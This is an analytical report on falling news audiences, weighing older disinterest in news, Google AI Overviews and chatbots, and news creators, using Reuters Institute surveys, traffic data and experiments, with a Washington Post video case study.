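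Hungary under Viktor Orbán offered a similar opening. Two channels there, Fókuszcsoport and Jólvanezígy, mix politics with jokes, and each had more than 240,000 subscribers by late 2025. Their producer said in The Star's *Hungarian podcasters push back against Orban's media dominance* (2025) that many viewers had no interest in public affairs before they found the programmes. Most of the channels' income came from YouTube, donations and merchandise, because sponsors were wary of politics. Hungarians who left a pro-government broadcaster for these channels would hardly harm journalism, even though an established publisher would lose part of its audience.

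Serbia's case is less clear. NUNS's *2026 Digital News Report*, a summary by a Serbian journalists' association, groups the country with Hungary, where creators can be crucial independent voices. The Reuters Institute instead groups it with the United States, Brazil, Mexico and Poland, where the best-known creators tend to be strident commentators on one side or the other. Both descriptions may be accurate, because a partisan can also be one of the few people publicly criticising a government. But creators outside official control are not necessarily independent of political camps.

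Orbán's defeat in 2026 makes Hungary a useful test of whether people followed creators because the government had captured the other outlets. If they did, some should go back to newspapers and broadcasters as those outlets regain their freedom. If nobody does, political control was probably not the main reason people followed creators.

### An older loss of interest in news

Researchers who stress older causes point first to falling demand for news. According to the Reuters Institute, the share of people with a strong interest in news fell from 59% in 2021 to 46% in 2026, while the share who avoid it at least sometimes rose from 29% in 2017 to 42%. Television news and publishers' own sites and apps have also lost audience since 2020, and much of that fall came before AI answers were widespread. These changes are far larger than the two percentage points that the Institute treats as noise.

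Richard Fletcher, the Institute's director of research, looked at how each medium loses people. His chapter, the Reuters Institute's *Different reasons why television, newspapers, and radio are losing their news audiences* (2026), covers 45 markets. The survey asked anyone who had not used a source in the past week whether they had once used it weekly or never had. Fletcher could then calculate two rates:

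adoption = current users + lapsed users

retention = current users ÷ adoption

For television news, 52% of people were current weekly users and 27% had lapsed, so adoption was 79% and retention was 66% (52 ÷ 79).

| Source | Adoption | Retention | Current weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television news | 79% | 66% | 52% |
| Radio news | 53% | 39% | about 21% |
| Newspapers | 49% | 27% | about 13% |

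Half the population never read newspapers regularly, and nearly three-quarters of those who did have stopped. Radio has kept only a slightly larger share of its audience. Most people did watch television regularly, so its decline comes mainly from people giving it up.

The outlook is worse among younger people. Only 37% of people aged 18 to 34 have ever used newspapers weekly. In the same group, 72% have regularly watched television news at some time, but only 51% of those still do, compared with 71% of older adopters. The gap is striking because younger people have had much less time to stop. News sites and apps resemble television more than print, with 71% adoption among both young and old but retention ten points lower among the young.

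Fletcher concludes that young people will probably not adopt their parents' news habits as they age. Older people read newspapers because their generation learned to, and few young people have learned to. In the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast*, he says that weekly newspaper use in Britain has fallen from about 60% in 2013 to about 10%, and television news use from 80% to roughly half. He calls the general move away from news "the bigger underlying trend". Social media have become the most widely used source in many countries largely because use of other sources has fallen.

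This fits Nelson's claim that people would not return if creators vanished. It also changes the advice publishers might take from Newman's forecast. Newspapers that lose money trying to attract people who never had the habit of reading them might do better to keep the readers they have. News sites have already attracted most young people at some point, so they need to find out why those people left.

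Fletcher's evidence is limited as a rival explanation because, as he acknowledges, his questions don't show when people stopped using a news source or what they did instead. Someone who once reached a news site through Google every week and now reads the AI answer would appear in his data as a lapsed user. Among people who gave up television news, 9% (about 2% of all respondents) now use none of the sources in the survey. Most of the rest still get news somewhere, and creators or AI may supply some of it.

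The timing of the decline is a stronger defence for AI companies than for creators. AI Overviews cannot have caused the fall of newspapers from 2013 onwards, but YouTube and Facebook existed throughout that period, and Fletcher himself links the decline to profound changes in how people get information. Low interest in news can explain why people search for it less often, but not why someone who has searched for a story would click less when an AI summary appears above the links.

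The case for older causes would be weaker if retention had held steady for years and then dropped sharply as AI answers arrived, especially among people whose interest in news had not changed. It would also be weaker if today's 30-year-olds took up newspapers and television news in their forties, because that would mean their age, rather than their upbringing, explains why they don't use them now.

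## Whether AI answers reduce visits to news sites

Google's AI Overviews reduce clicks to websites. In a randomised experiment in early 2026, they cut clicks by nearly 40% on the searches where they appeared, or about 15% across all searches. News sites' search traffic fell by far more than 15% in roughly the same year, so Overviews are probably one of several causes.

### How an AI Overview removes a click

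Suppose someone asks Google how long to boil an egg. If Google's systems decide to show an AI Overview, they then retrieve relevant pages, and a language model uses them to write a few sentences with links to some of the pages. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) likens this to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model draws on documents it has just looked up as well as its training. The person reads "seven minutes" in the Overview and doesn't click a link, so the cookery site that supplied the timing gets no visit.

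An Overview that fails to answer the question can still reduce visits to a site, because it pushes the ordinary results down the screen, where fewer people look.

Lifestyle and utility pages are the most exposed because they answer questions with short, stable answers on which many sites agree. Breaking news, such as an explosion an hour ago, is harder to summarize because there are few sources, the facts keep changing, and a mistake could do harm. Google has said that it shows an Overview where it has "high confidence in the quality of the responses", and it must often lack that confidence about breaking news. Many people who search for news also type a publisher's name because they want that site, so a summary is of little use to them.

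Figures from Digital Content Next, an American trade body for publishers, fit this pattern. Over eight weeks in mid-2025, its members' search referrals fell by a median of 10% from a year earlier. The fall was 14% for non-news brands and 7% for news brands, according to *Does AI hurt search traffic… or not?* in the marketing newsletter Stacked Marketer.

The partial exemption for hard news that Newman described in January has probably weakened since. It was never a commitment, because Google's confidence test does not mention news. Overviews have also become much more common, appearing on about 18% of searches in one American study in March 2025 and on 42% in another in early 2026. The two studies used different people and methods, but growth that large has probably reached questions on the edge of the news, such as who a new minister is or what a budget contains. Google also puts Preferred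 Sources labels inside Overviews, which would be pointless if Overviews never drew on news. This evidence does not show how often an Overview appears above a breaking story, and those searches may still be better protected than the rest. The exemption never covered chatbots, which will answer a question about this morning's court ruling.

### How far visits have fallen

Chartbeat counts page views through code on its customers' sites and records where each reader came from. Newman used its figures in January, and Abu-Fadel (2026) reported newer ones in *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%*. Similarweb estimates traffic from outside the sites, and Flynn and Fischer (2026) charted its estimates for the American news site Axios in *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic*. Abu-Fadel (2026) summarised a separate analysis by Press Gazette in *Current top 10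 US news sites lost 32% of traffic*. The Association of Online Publishers (AOP), a British trade body, commissioned a study of 10.8 billion page views, which Reeves (2026) described in *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve*.

| Data | Sample | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chartbeat, in Newman's forecast | News sites worldwide | November 2024 to November 2025 | Google search referrals −33% (US −38%) |
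| Chartbeat, in Abu-Fadel | Hundreds of publishers | July 2025 to July 2026 | Google search referrals −40% |
| Similarweb, in Flynn and Fischer | Top US news sites | November 2024 to August 2026 | All visits −30% |
| Press Gazette, in Abu-Fadel | 50 largest US news sites | July 2024 to July 2026 | All visits −37% |
| AOP, in Reeves | Eight UK publishing groups | First to second quarter of 2025 | Google search referrals −7.1% |

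Abu-Fadel said the 40% decline was twice as steep as the previous year's, which implies a fall of about 20% from July 2024 to July 2025. If Chartbeat followed the same sites throughout, they kept 48 of every 100 search referrals over the two consecutive years (0.8 × 0.6). This is a safer estimate than the 60% fall produced by multiplying the two Chartbeat figures. Their periods overlap from July to November 2025, so multiplying them counts four months of losses twice, and the two samples may contain different sites.

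Small publishers have lost the most search traffic. According to Chartbeat figures reported by Search Engine Land, sites with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day lost 60% of their search referrals over two years, sites with 10,000 to 100,000 lost 47%, and larger sites lost 22%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 34% fall in a single year that Chartbeat gave for Google search overall, because large sites presumably supply most of the traffic. Either large sites gained search visits in the first of the two years, or the overall figure gives small sites more weight than their share of traffic.

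Axios charted Similarweb data showing a fall from about 68 million visits to 47.6 million, and labelled the series as total traffic. That can't be a monthly total for any group that includes CNN, which had 124.4 million visits from search alone in July 2024. It may be a daily count or an average per site, but the percentage fall is the same either way.

CNN's search visits had fallen 61% to 48.4 million a month by July 2026, the steepest drop among the ten biggest American news sites. CNN mainly publishes hard news, so any protection the exemption gave did not prevent this drop.

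The AOP study covers only two quarters. Reeves projects that if referrals keep falling by 7.1% a quarter, page views from Google will have halved by the third quarter of 2027. The arithmetic is right, since nine such quarters leave 52% of the original traffic. But comparing winter with spring can pick up seasonal changes in how much people read, and a trade body that wants concessions from Google has an interest in a steep projection.

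Individual companies have reported bigger losses. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, has said that Overviews lowered its click-through rate by up to 89%. That figure covers only searches where an Overview appeared, so it does not measure the Mail's overall loss of search traffic. Reach, which owns the Daily Mirror, reported a 46% fall in traffic from Google Discover. Overviews above search results cannot have caused that directly, because people see Discover without searching. Changes to what Google shows in Discover, including its AI features, are more plausible causes.

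Total page views have fallen much less than any of these figures. *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (Axios, 2026) reports that weekly page views across Chartbeat's publishers fell by only 6% between 2024 and 2025, which Axios considered normal for a year with fewer elections and different news events. A large fall in search traffic has little effect on the total if search supplies a small share of page views. For example, when a source that supplies 20% of page views shrinks by 40%, the total drops by 8% if other traffic holds steady. Southern's *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers* (2026) reports that search supplied 12% of those publishers' page views by the third quarter of 2026. Southern warns that a lower share does not prove that search sent fewer readers, since the share also falls when other sources grow.

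Other sources of traffic did grow, including direct visits, internal traffic and "dark social" (visits from emails, apps and private messages that leave no record of their origin), according to Southern's *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (2026). Internal traffic, meaning clicks from one page of a site to another, rose from about 38% of news sites' page views in 2024 to about 41% from November 2025, according to Chartbeat's *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026). The 6% figure is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because a publisher can lose visitors and still keep its page views steady by persuading its existing readers to open more pages.

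### What experiments attribute to AI

None of these traffic figures isolates the effect of AI from other changes in the same months. A first step is to compare searches with and without an Overview, which the Pew Research Center did using the March 2025 browsing records of about 900 American adults. People clicked on a search result in 15% of visits to pages without an Overview and 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked on a source cited in the Overview in only 1% of those visits, and they were more likely to end their browsing session after seeing an Overview. The same figures appear in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026).

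The researchers do not claim that Overviews cause people to click less. Google chooses which searches get an Overview, and it may choose questions with quick answers, which would produce few clicks even without one.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning who would see Overviews. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 Americans through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and had them install a Chrome extension. For 396 of them, the extension only recorded what they did. For another 374, it also removed any Overview before it appeared and moved the other results up to fill the space. Over 95% of people in both groups noticed no change or were unsure. The extension sent the remaining 295 participants to AI Mode.

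The first two groups made 70,132 searches over two weeks. When Google produced an Overview, people who could see it made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, 38% fewer than the 0.61 made by people whose Overview the extension had hidden. When the Overview was visible, 72% of searches led to no outside click, compared with 54% when it was hidden. On searches that triggered no Overview, the groups made 0.63 and 0.66 clicks, a difference small enough to be chance. A revised version in June put the reduction at 39.8%, PPC Land reported.

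The counts include clicks on links inside the Overview, so those links did not make up for the loss. Agarwal and Sen later wrote that these links supplied about 8% of all clicks. Sites at the top of the ordinary results lost the most clicks. The first result got about half as many clicks when an Overview appeared above it (0.12 per search, against 0.23 without one).

More than 80% of Overviews appeared at the top of the page, and nearly all the lost clicks came from those searches. Hiding Overviews that appeared lower down made no difference to clicks. However, Google might be putting Overviews at the top for the questions they answer best, so moving them down the page might not bring all the clicks back.

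The two groups also made about the same number of searches over the two weeks, so Overviews did not produce the extra searching that Reid describes in that time. Habits may take longer to change.

These results support Pew's simple comparison. In the group that used Google as normal, searches with an Overview produced 40% fewer clicks than searches without one (0.38 against 0.63). Hiding the Overview closed nearly the whole gap, so most of the difference in this sample came from the Overview rather than the kind of question.

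The effect across all searches is smaller, because 58 in every 100 had no Overview. Those 58 produced about 37 clicks. The other 42 produced 16 clicks, but would have produced about 26 without Overviews. Overviews therefore reduced the total from about 63 clicks to 53, or by roughly 15%.

That figure covers every kind of website, and Agarwal and Sen had no separate result for news. They studied only desktop computers. An Overview fills more of the screen on a phone, which might make its effect larger. People who do paid research tasks may also be quicker than most at finding things online. The participants in AI Mode clicked through to publishers even less, but so many of them removed the extension or found ways around it that those who stayed don't represent everyone else well.

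*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses a natural experiment, in which events outside the researchers' control expose some people to a change and not others. Google made Overviews standard for American users in May 2024 but did not start doing so in the European Union until 2025. The paper compares monthly visits from search engines to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with visits to the German versions of the same articles, from December 2023 to December 2024.

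Average monthly visits per English article fell from 4,222 before the launch to 3,559 after it, which is 84.3% of the earlier level. Visits per German article fell from 624 to 557, or to 89.2% of the earlier level, though most German readers had no Overviews. Dividing 84.3 by 89.2 gives 94.5%, so English visits were about 5.5% lower than if they had followed the German trend. The same comparison with French articles gives a 4.8% reduction. Someone who looked only at the English figures would have blamed Overviews for a fall of almost 16%, about three times the estimated effect, and it is easy to make the same mistake with news traffic.

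The Wikipedia estimate is smaller than the experiment's 38% partly because it includes many readers who never saw an Overview. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If the whole 5.45% loss fell on those readers, their visits would have dropped by about 14% (5.45 ÷ 0.40), and even they saw Overviews on only some searches. The estimate could also be too high if English speakers took up ChatGPT faster than Germans during 2024, because the calculation would count visits lost to ChatGPT as losses to Overviews.

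Overviews don't hurt every site. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research by Zhang and colleagues, who found that Reddit communities had more comments and more commenters after exposure to Overviews. Overviews often link to Reddit, although it seldom ranks near the top of ordinary results. A news site that already ranks first has the most clicks to lose and can gain little visibility from being linked in an Overview.

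### What else could explain the fall

If the 15% applied to news sites, it would account for well under half of the 40% decline. Even that would overstate the share due to Overviews, because the experiment measured their full effect since they began, while the 40% covers only one year's change. Overviews would have to harm news sites much more than other sites to explain the whole decline.

Part of the decline in some datasets arises because they start when news traffic was unusually high. In July 2024 a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump and Joe Biden withdrew from the American presidential race, and the election followed in November. Traffic was bound to fall from those peaks, and the election may be why Chartbeat's first figure was worse for the United States than for the world. But the steeper fall of 40% runs from July 2025, after the election. Declining interest in news does not easily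 explain that fall either, because interest has dropped by only two or three percentage points a year since 2021.

Google also changes how it ranks pages, which can shift visits from a publisher to a forum or a video even when no AI summary appears. Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*, but Overviews were available only in the last of those three years. The same article gives an estimate that up to 68% of American Google searches ended without a click to a publicly available website in early 2026. Overviews cannot explain most of those, because about half of searches in Agarwal and Sen's experiment produced no click even when no Overview appeared.

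Changes in how people reach links may account for a little more of the decline in search visits. Dark social, meaning visits with no recorded source, grew from about 7% of page views across Chartbeat's network in 2024 to 10% in January 2026. If some of those readers started from a search in an app that doesn't pass on their origin, their visits count as lost search traffic even though they still reached the site.

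Regional differences in search traffic are another reason to consider causes other than Overviews. Chartbeat's data for the second quarter of 2026, reported by PPC Land, showed search traffic holding steady or growing in Africa and Central Asia, although Google had extended Overviews to more than 100 countries by early 2025. But growth in the number of people online could be hiding losses in those regions.

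Some causes of the decline that the experiment could not detect involve AI. A person who asks ChatGPT for a recipe never makes the Google search, and the browser extension had no effect on that choice. UCLA Anderson Review describes research in which people who adopted chatbots went on to make fewer web searches. Two weeks without Overviews would also not undo a habit of expecting an answer on the results page. The decline sped up as Overviews spread and AI Mode grew, which makes AI the most likely reason for the acceleration, although ranking changes and the news cycle probably explain much of the longer decline.

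### What the 43% forecast implies

The executives' average forecast of a 43% fall over three years is equivalent to a fall of about 17% a year, because each year's fall is measured from the previous year's level (0.83 × 0.83 × 0.83 ≈ 0.57). The table gives yearly rates for the other forecasts and two of the measured declines, calculated in the same way.

| Forecast or pace | Fall per year | Fall over three years |
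|---|---|---|
| The few most optimistic executives | Under 7% | Under 20% |
| Average executive | 17% | 43% |
| AOP's quarterly pace in early 2025 | 26% | 59% |
| The most pessimistic fifth of executives | Over 37% | Over 75% |
| Chartbeat's pace, July 2025 to July 2026 | 40% | 78% |

The latest rate of decline in Chartbeat's data matches the forecasts of the most pessimistic fifth of executives. A publisher that lost 40% in the first year would reach the average forecast after losing only another 5% over the next two years. The executives have not yet been proved wrong, because part of that 40% fall had already happened when they answered in November and December 2025.

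Overviews alone are unlikely to sustain such a pace. If they appeared on every search and cut clicks by 38% each time, total clicks would be 38% lower than with no Overviews. About 15% of clicks have already been lost, so extending Overviews to all remaining searches would remove about 27% of the clicks that are left. A 78% fall would require something more, such as a large shift from ordinary search to AI Mode or chatbots. Publishers are also less likely to lose some of the remaining traffic, because it comes from people who type a newspaper's name into Google to reach its site.

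Some people in the industry think the forecasts are too gloomy. The Lenfest Institute's *Everyone’s bracing for the search apocalypse. But are we all feeling fine?* (2026) describes a poll of newspaper executives, many of whom had already been through the worst of the decline and might be too pessimistic about the rest of it. This is plausible for papers with little search traffic left to lose, but harder to believe of publishers in general while Chartbeat's annual figure is getting worse.

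### How much traffic chatbots send

Chatbots are still a minor source of news. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 audience survey, 10% of people used one for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and 1% called it their main source. Press Gazette noted that use was not rising in Britain or the United States. The switch to chatbots for news therefore cannot explain much of the recent fall in American news traffic. Publishers with many recipes, product reviews or travel guides could still be losing visits from people who use chatbots for those things instead and would not call that getting news.

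Chatbots send very little traffic to publishers. In the Chartbeat data in Newman's forecast, Google search sent 500 times as many referrals as ChatGPT. Search Engine Land reported that ChatGPT's referrals had tripled, but they still supplied less than 1% of publishers' traffic. Generative AI accounted for 0.4% of visits to the 50 largest American news sites in Press Gazette's analysis.

ChatGPT sends far too few visits to offset a large fall in search traffic. Google search sent 500 visits for every one from ChatGPT, so a 40% fall would remove 200, and ChatGPT's referrals would have to grow about 200-fold to replace them. Some visits from chatbot apps may be hidden in dark social, but even if the true number were several times higher, the gap would still be very large.

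Surveys can suggest that chatbot users click more often than this. The Reuters Institute found that 42% of people who get news from chatbots say they often or always click through to the sources. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* gives 4%. Both are correct, because the 4% is a share of everyone surveyed. Only 10% of respondents use chatbots for news, and 42% of 10% is about 4%. The Decoder placed its 4% next to a figure for trust among active users, so readers could easily think that only 4% of chatbot users click regularly.

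Even the 42% is probably too high as a measure of behaviour, since it relies on memory and people mean different things by "often". In Pew's browsing records, people clicked on a cited source in 1% of visits to pages with an Overview. A chatbot is a different product, and people who ask it about the news may be more curious than someone looking up a simple fact. But if four in ten of them regularly followed the links, chatbots would probably supply more than 0.4% of visits to the largest American news sites.

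## Whether creators take audiences from news organisations

Many people get news from creators, but few rely on them for most of it. In its 2026 Digital News Report, the Reuters Institute found that 27% of respondents across 48 markets had seen news in the past week from creators who focus on it, such as Philip DeFranco in the United States. The figure rises to 46% if it includes creators who mainly entertain and sometimes discuss current affairs, such as Penguinz0, a YouTuber who first became known for gaming.

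The Institute concludes that most people use creators alongside established news rather than instead of it. If so, the 70% of executives who worry about losing attention to creators may be worrying too much. But the survey is much better evidence of how people combine sources than of whether creators have led them to spend less time with publishers.

### How many people rely on creators

The Institute asked the 27% how far news-focused creators met their news needs, and 47% of them answered "most" or "all". As a share of everyone surveyed, that is:

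0.27 × 0.47 ≈ 0.13

Thirteen percent of respondents feel that news creators meet most or all of their news needs, including 3% who say creators meet all of them. The other 87% get only some of what they need from creators, or none. The Institute also describes the 3% as people who get news only from creators, though it acknowledges that they may use other sources too. Someone with little interest in news could feel that five minutes of TikTok a day meets all their needs.

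The average hides very large differences between countries. This table combines figures from the main report and from the Reuters Institute's chapter on creators.

| Market | Most or all news needs met by news-focused creators |
|---|---|
| Nigeria | 34% |
| Kenya | 33% |
| Thailand | 26% |
| Peru | 23% |
| Mexico | 19% |
| United States | 15% |
| Hungary | 15% |
| Average of all markets | 13% |
| Netherlands | 2% |

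The Nigerian and Kenyan figures cover only younger English speakers online, so they are probably too high. People rely on creators most in countries where many call social media and video networks their main source of news, and age explains part of that. Around three-quarters of Kenya's population is under 35, compared with about a quarter of Japan's. Even in Kenya, only around 7% get their news solely from creators.

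The 13% may understate reliance on creators because the question about needs covered only news-focused creators. It left out the 19% of respondents (46 minus 27) who got news from entertainers and other creators but not from news-focused ones. Some of them may depend on a comedian's podcast as heavily as other respondents do on DeFranco.

### What the overlap with traditional news can prove

The Institute calls creators a complement mainly because their followers use more traditional media than the average respondent. It checked this for online news brands in Nigeria and Kenya, where creators are most popular, and in Denmark and the Netherlands, where they are least popular. Every brand except the website of Ekstra Bladet, a Danish tabloid, reached a larger share of creators' followers than of the whole population. The pattern is consistent enough to show that people who follow creators have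 not generally abandoned publishers.

It doesn't rule out a smaller loss, because people who are keen on news tend to use more of everything. In Britain, people who pay for online news are more likely than average to get some news from creators. People who use chatbots for news also seem more open to influencers. In each case, a strong interest in news probably explains both habits, rather than one habit causing the other.

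This can hide a loss. Suppose a town has 50 keen news users, who each use five news brands, and 50 others, who each use one. All the keen users start following creators, and each drops one brand because of it. In a survey taken afterwards, creators' followers would use four brands on average, compared with 2.5 for the whole town. Creators would seem to complement news brands, even though the town's average had fallen from 3 to 2.5. The Institute compared creators' followers with the population as a whole. A fairer comparison would be with people who are equally interested in news but don't follow creators.

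A question about weekly use also cannot measure changes in the time people spend. Someone who used to watch half an hour of television news every evening, and now watches one bulletin on Sunday and creators for the rest of the week, would count as a weekly viewer of television news both before and after the change. The Institute similarly notes that television may still be ahead in minutes watched, even though it found that more people watch news video online than watch television news in 45 of the 48 markets.

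The survey has only one year of answers about news needs, so it can't show whether the 13% is rising, but there is some reason to think it will. The Institute groups respondents by how often they follow the news and how much it interests them. Since 2021, the most engaged group has shrunk from 29% to 22%, while the least engaged has grown from 16% to 25%. The Institute thinks the 3% who get everything they need from creators are probably less interested in news than most. If the people who use both creators and publishers are mostly keen news users, using both may become less common as the number of keen users falls.

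Researchers could settle much of this with a measure of displacement:

displacement = minutes lost by publishers ÷ minutes gained by creators

A result of 1 would mean that all the time people spent with creators came from publishers, and 0 would mean that none of it did. A negative result would mean that creators were sending people to publishers. A study could supply both figures by tracking people who start following creators and similar people who don't, provided it recorded minutes on every device and counted a BBC clip on TikTok as time spent with the BBC. An experiment would give stronger evidence. It could pay randomly chosen people to keep the creators they follow muted for several months and record whether they went back to news sites.

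The time-use figures in the Institute's 2026 research do not establish whether creators take audiences from news organisations. The Reuters Institute's *From broadcast news to streaming and platforms* (2026) cites an estimate from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, that people in the UK spend an average of 51 minutes a day on YouTube, 28 on TikTok and 20 on Instagram. These figures cover all use of the three services, including music and football highlights. They show how much time publishers are competing for, but not how much of it people previously spent on news.

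### News video moves to platforms

The survey shows a clear change in where people watch news. The share of respondents who watched news video on a publisher's own site or app in a typical week fell from 33% in 2021 to 23% in 2026, a drop of almost a third. The fall appears to have come in two steps, about five points by 2023 and another five in the past year.

In 2026, 77% of people watched news video online each week, and for the first time a majority did so in every market. Between 2023 and 2026, the share watching news video rose by seven percentage points on TikTok, five on Instagram, three on Facebook and two on YouTube. Some of the growth may have come from platforms' decisions rather than viewers' preferences, as Meta announced in 2025 that it would show more news on Facebook.

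Publishers post on platforms too, so these figures are weaker evidence of a shift to creators than they are often taken to be. A person who stops watching clips on the Guardian's site and starts watching the Guardian on Instagram adds to both the decline on publishers' sites and the growth on platforms. The Reuters Institute cannot estimate how much of the viewing on platforms goes to publishers' videos, but it expects some publishers' share to have grown significantly. Publishers have therefore lost viewers in the places they control, and an unknown number of those viewers have gone to creators.

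The effect of creators probably also differs by platform. Most people who get news on TikTok (54%) and Instagram (55%) say they mainly come across it while they are there for other reasons. A creator's 90-second video about a budget, seen that way, has probably replaced a recipe or dance video rather than a news bulletin. On YouTube, by contrast, 55% of the people who get news there do so on purpose, and 23% of those who watch news video there watch videos longer than 20 minutes. Among people who watch news on YouTube, 52% of those aged 18 to 24 watch videos of more than five minutes, compared with 41% of those over 55.

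Viewers can also watch YouTube on television, where it competes with broadcasters for evening audiences. Across 27 markets, 27% of people watch news on a smart TV through apps such as YouTube. Some channels now look much like broadcasters. Kanał Zero in Poland has 2.2 million subscribers and gave the former president Andrzej Duda a series. Luzu TV in Argentina has more than three million subscribers. If creators are taking time directly from news organisations, long programmes like these are a more likely cause than short clips.

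The move to platforms has gone furthest among the young. Among people aged 18 to 24, 52% say their main source of news is social media, video networks or AI chatbots, while about 20% name the next most popular source. The 52% includes chatbots, so it can't be compared directly with earlier figures for social media alone. Publishers' sites and apps are no longer the main source for any age group, and among people under 35 their use has fallen faster than that of television news.

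Across all ages, 12% now get news only from social media and video networks, twice the share in 2020. Just 3% of respondents say that news-focused creators meet all their needs, so at least three-quarters of that 12% do not find those creators sufficient. The Institute thinks many of them have mainly stopped looking for news, rather than chosen creators over newspapers, and see it occasionally while doing something else. A publisher would be unlikely to win such people back by outperforming a particular YouTuber.

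### Who the leading creators are

Which audiences creators might take from publishers also depends on what the creators make. An hour of political talk competes with a newspaper's columnists and a broadcaster's debate programmes, while a two-minute guide to tariffs competes with a news story.

The Reuters Institute's 2025 study of 24 countries is the broadest attempt to identify the leading creators. In the 2024 and 2025 surveys, people who used social networks for news could type in the names of the sources they paid most attention to. In 2025, the Institute asked each of them about one network, picked at random from those they used, and let them give up to three names for each type of source. Respondents named around 40,000 different individuals. The researchers corrected misspellings and grouped the answers twice, once with data-cleaning software and once with ChatGPT, and checked both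 results by hand.

This method finds creators that researchers would not have thought to list. The Institute acknowledges that it doesn't show what share of a country's population follows each one, because people name whoever comes to mind. The lists also include some politicians and working journalists.

Respondents named commentators more often than any other type of creator. These include Tucker Carlson, Joe Rogan and Piers Morgan, host of Uncensored, and the great majority are men. Commentary is free of the impartiality rules that apply to broadcasters in some countries. The counts measure how often people mention a creator, not what the creator publishes, so they don't show that most creators' output is opinion, although they are sometimes used to suggest it. Finding the share of opinion would require classifying a sample of each creator's videos, and the results would depend on whether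 a joke about a minister counts as opinion.

Commentators' success has varied by country. In the United States, Brazil and India, the Institute found evidence that some commentators' shows attract as much attention as mainstream talk shows. In Spain, Argentina, France and Norway, traditional publishers have made better use of social networks and kept more of the audience there. Net Influencer's *News creators rival traditional media for audience attention, global study shows* lists Brazil, Mexico, Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand and the United States as countries where people on social platforms often pay more attention to creators than to news brands. That comparison excludes people who read news on publishers' own sites or watch it on television.

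The June 2026 chapter on creators confirms that some of the leading names are partisan. In Brazil, respondents most often named Nikolas Ferreira, a right-wing politician and commentator with eight million followers across YouTube, X and Instagram. Felipe Neto, on the left, has 80 million followers on social media. Americans named former television presenters such as Carlson and Don Lemon, along with younger people who started online. One is Aaron Parnas, a progressive 26-year-old former lawyer with more than five million TikTok followers.

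Elsewhere, the leading creators mostly explain the news. Dylan Page, who tops the British list, has 19 million followers on TikTok, and the team behind Ac2ality in Spain has seven million. In the Czech Republic, Karel Kovář, known as Kovy, has an audience with an average age of 26. According to the 2025 study, explainers like these were educating people about politics but also taking attention away from traditional media, which often struggle to reach young people. This is less reassuring for publishers than the Institute's general conclusion in 2026. The two findings are compatible only if creators take some attention from publishers but their followers continue to use publishers too.

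In smaller countries, the competition may come from abroad. Respondents in Ireland, Canada and Switzerland often named foreign creators, including Rogan, the hosts of the British podcast The Rest Is Politics and Fabrizio Romano, an Italian who breaks football transfer news. Ireland has few well-known news creators of its own, but an Irish sports desk can still lose readers to Romano.

### How Dave Jorgenson overtook his old channel

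Dave Jorgenson made videos for The Washington Post and then made similar ones for himself, which offers a rare chance to watch an audience move from a news organisation to a creator. According to his speaker biography from the conference organiser Page (2026), he launched the Post's TikTok account in May 2019. Over six years it grew into Washington Post Universe, with 1.9 million followers on TikTok and 680,000 on YouTube.

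Jorgenson was using the name Local News International before he left the Post. Nieman Lab (2025) described the first episode of a series with that title in February 2025 and told readers where to follow him on YouTube. In July 2025 he turned it into a company with Micah Gelman, the Post's director of video, and Lauren Saks, its deputy director, who both left at the same time as he did. The newspaper therefore lost its best-known presenter and the two people who ran his department.

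Jorgenson openly wanted the Post's viewers. Brooker (2026), in *How Dave Jorgenson took the Washington Post video audience with him*, quotes him as saying the company was "basically trying to get all those followers". Monthly views on Washington Post Universe's YouTube channel fell 85%, from 54 million in April 2025 to 8.2 million in September. But April was the channel's peak, and Jorgenson was still at the Post for the first three months of that period, so his departure may not explain the whole fall.

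Brooker also gives figures for January 2026, six months after the split. The last column of the table shows total views divided by the number of videos.

| Channel | Videos | Total views | Views per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local News International, YouTube | 14 | 22.4 million | 1.60 million |
| Washington Post Universe, YouTube | 9 | 3.2 million | 0.36 million |
| The Washington Post, YouTube | 139 | 20.7 million | 0.15 million |
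| Local News International, TikTok | 13 | 2.2 million | 0.17 million |
| Washington Post Universe, TikTok | 8 | 1.9 million | 0.24 million |

On YouTube, Jorgenson's company had seven times as many views as the channel that used to carry his videos. It also had slightly more views than the Post's main channel, which published ten times as many videos. The Post's two channels combined were still slightly ahead, with 23.9 million views. Jorgenson's company and the Post were much closer on TikTok, where the Post's account still got more views per video.

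Local News International overtook Washington Post Universe in views but had far fewer followers. In February 2026 it had about 258,000 subscribers on YouTube and 220,000 followers on TikTok. By August, according to CJR's *Defusing Misinformation Through Humor* (2026), it had more than 425,000 on YouTube and nearly 350,000 on TikTok, and was profitable. Most of the Post's 1.9 million TikTok followers had still not followed it there. Views are the better guide to its success, because recommendation feeds show people videos from accounts they don't follow.

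Even if every view of Jorgenson's channel, Local News International, had come at the Post's expense, it would account for only 44% of the Post's lost YouTube views. Washington Post Universe's monthly views fell by about 51 million between April 2025 and January 2026, while Local News International had 22.4 million in January. The true share is probably lower, since Jorgenson says he has also reached people who had not followed him elsewhere.

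The Post's own choices must explain some of the rest. Jorgenson says he left partly because video wasn't getting the support it needed. During job cuts in February 2026, the executive editor, Matt Murray, told staff that areas such as video had not kept up with changes in how people get news. Later in the year, *Nobody Asked for This Washington Post Podcast* reported that the Post's TikTok account had stopped posting original video. A newspaper that continues to make good videos after its star leaves might keep more of the audience.

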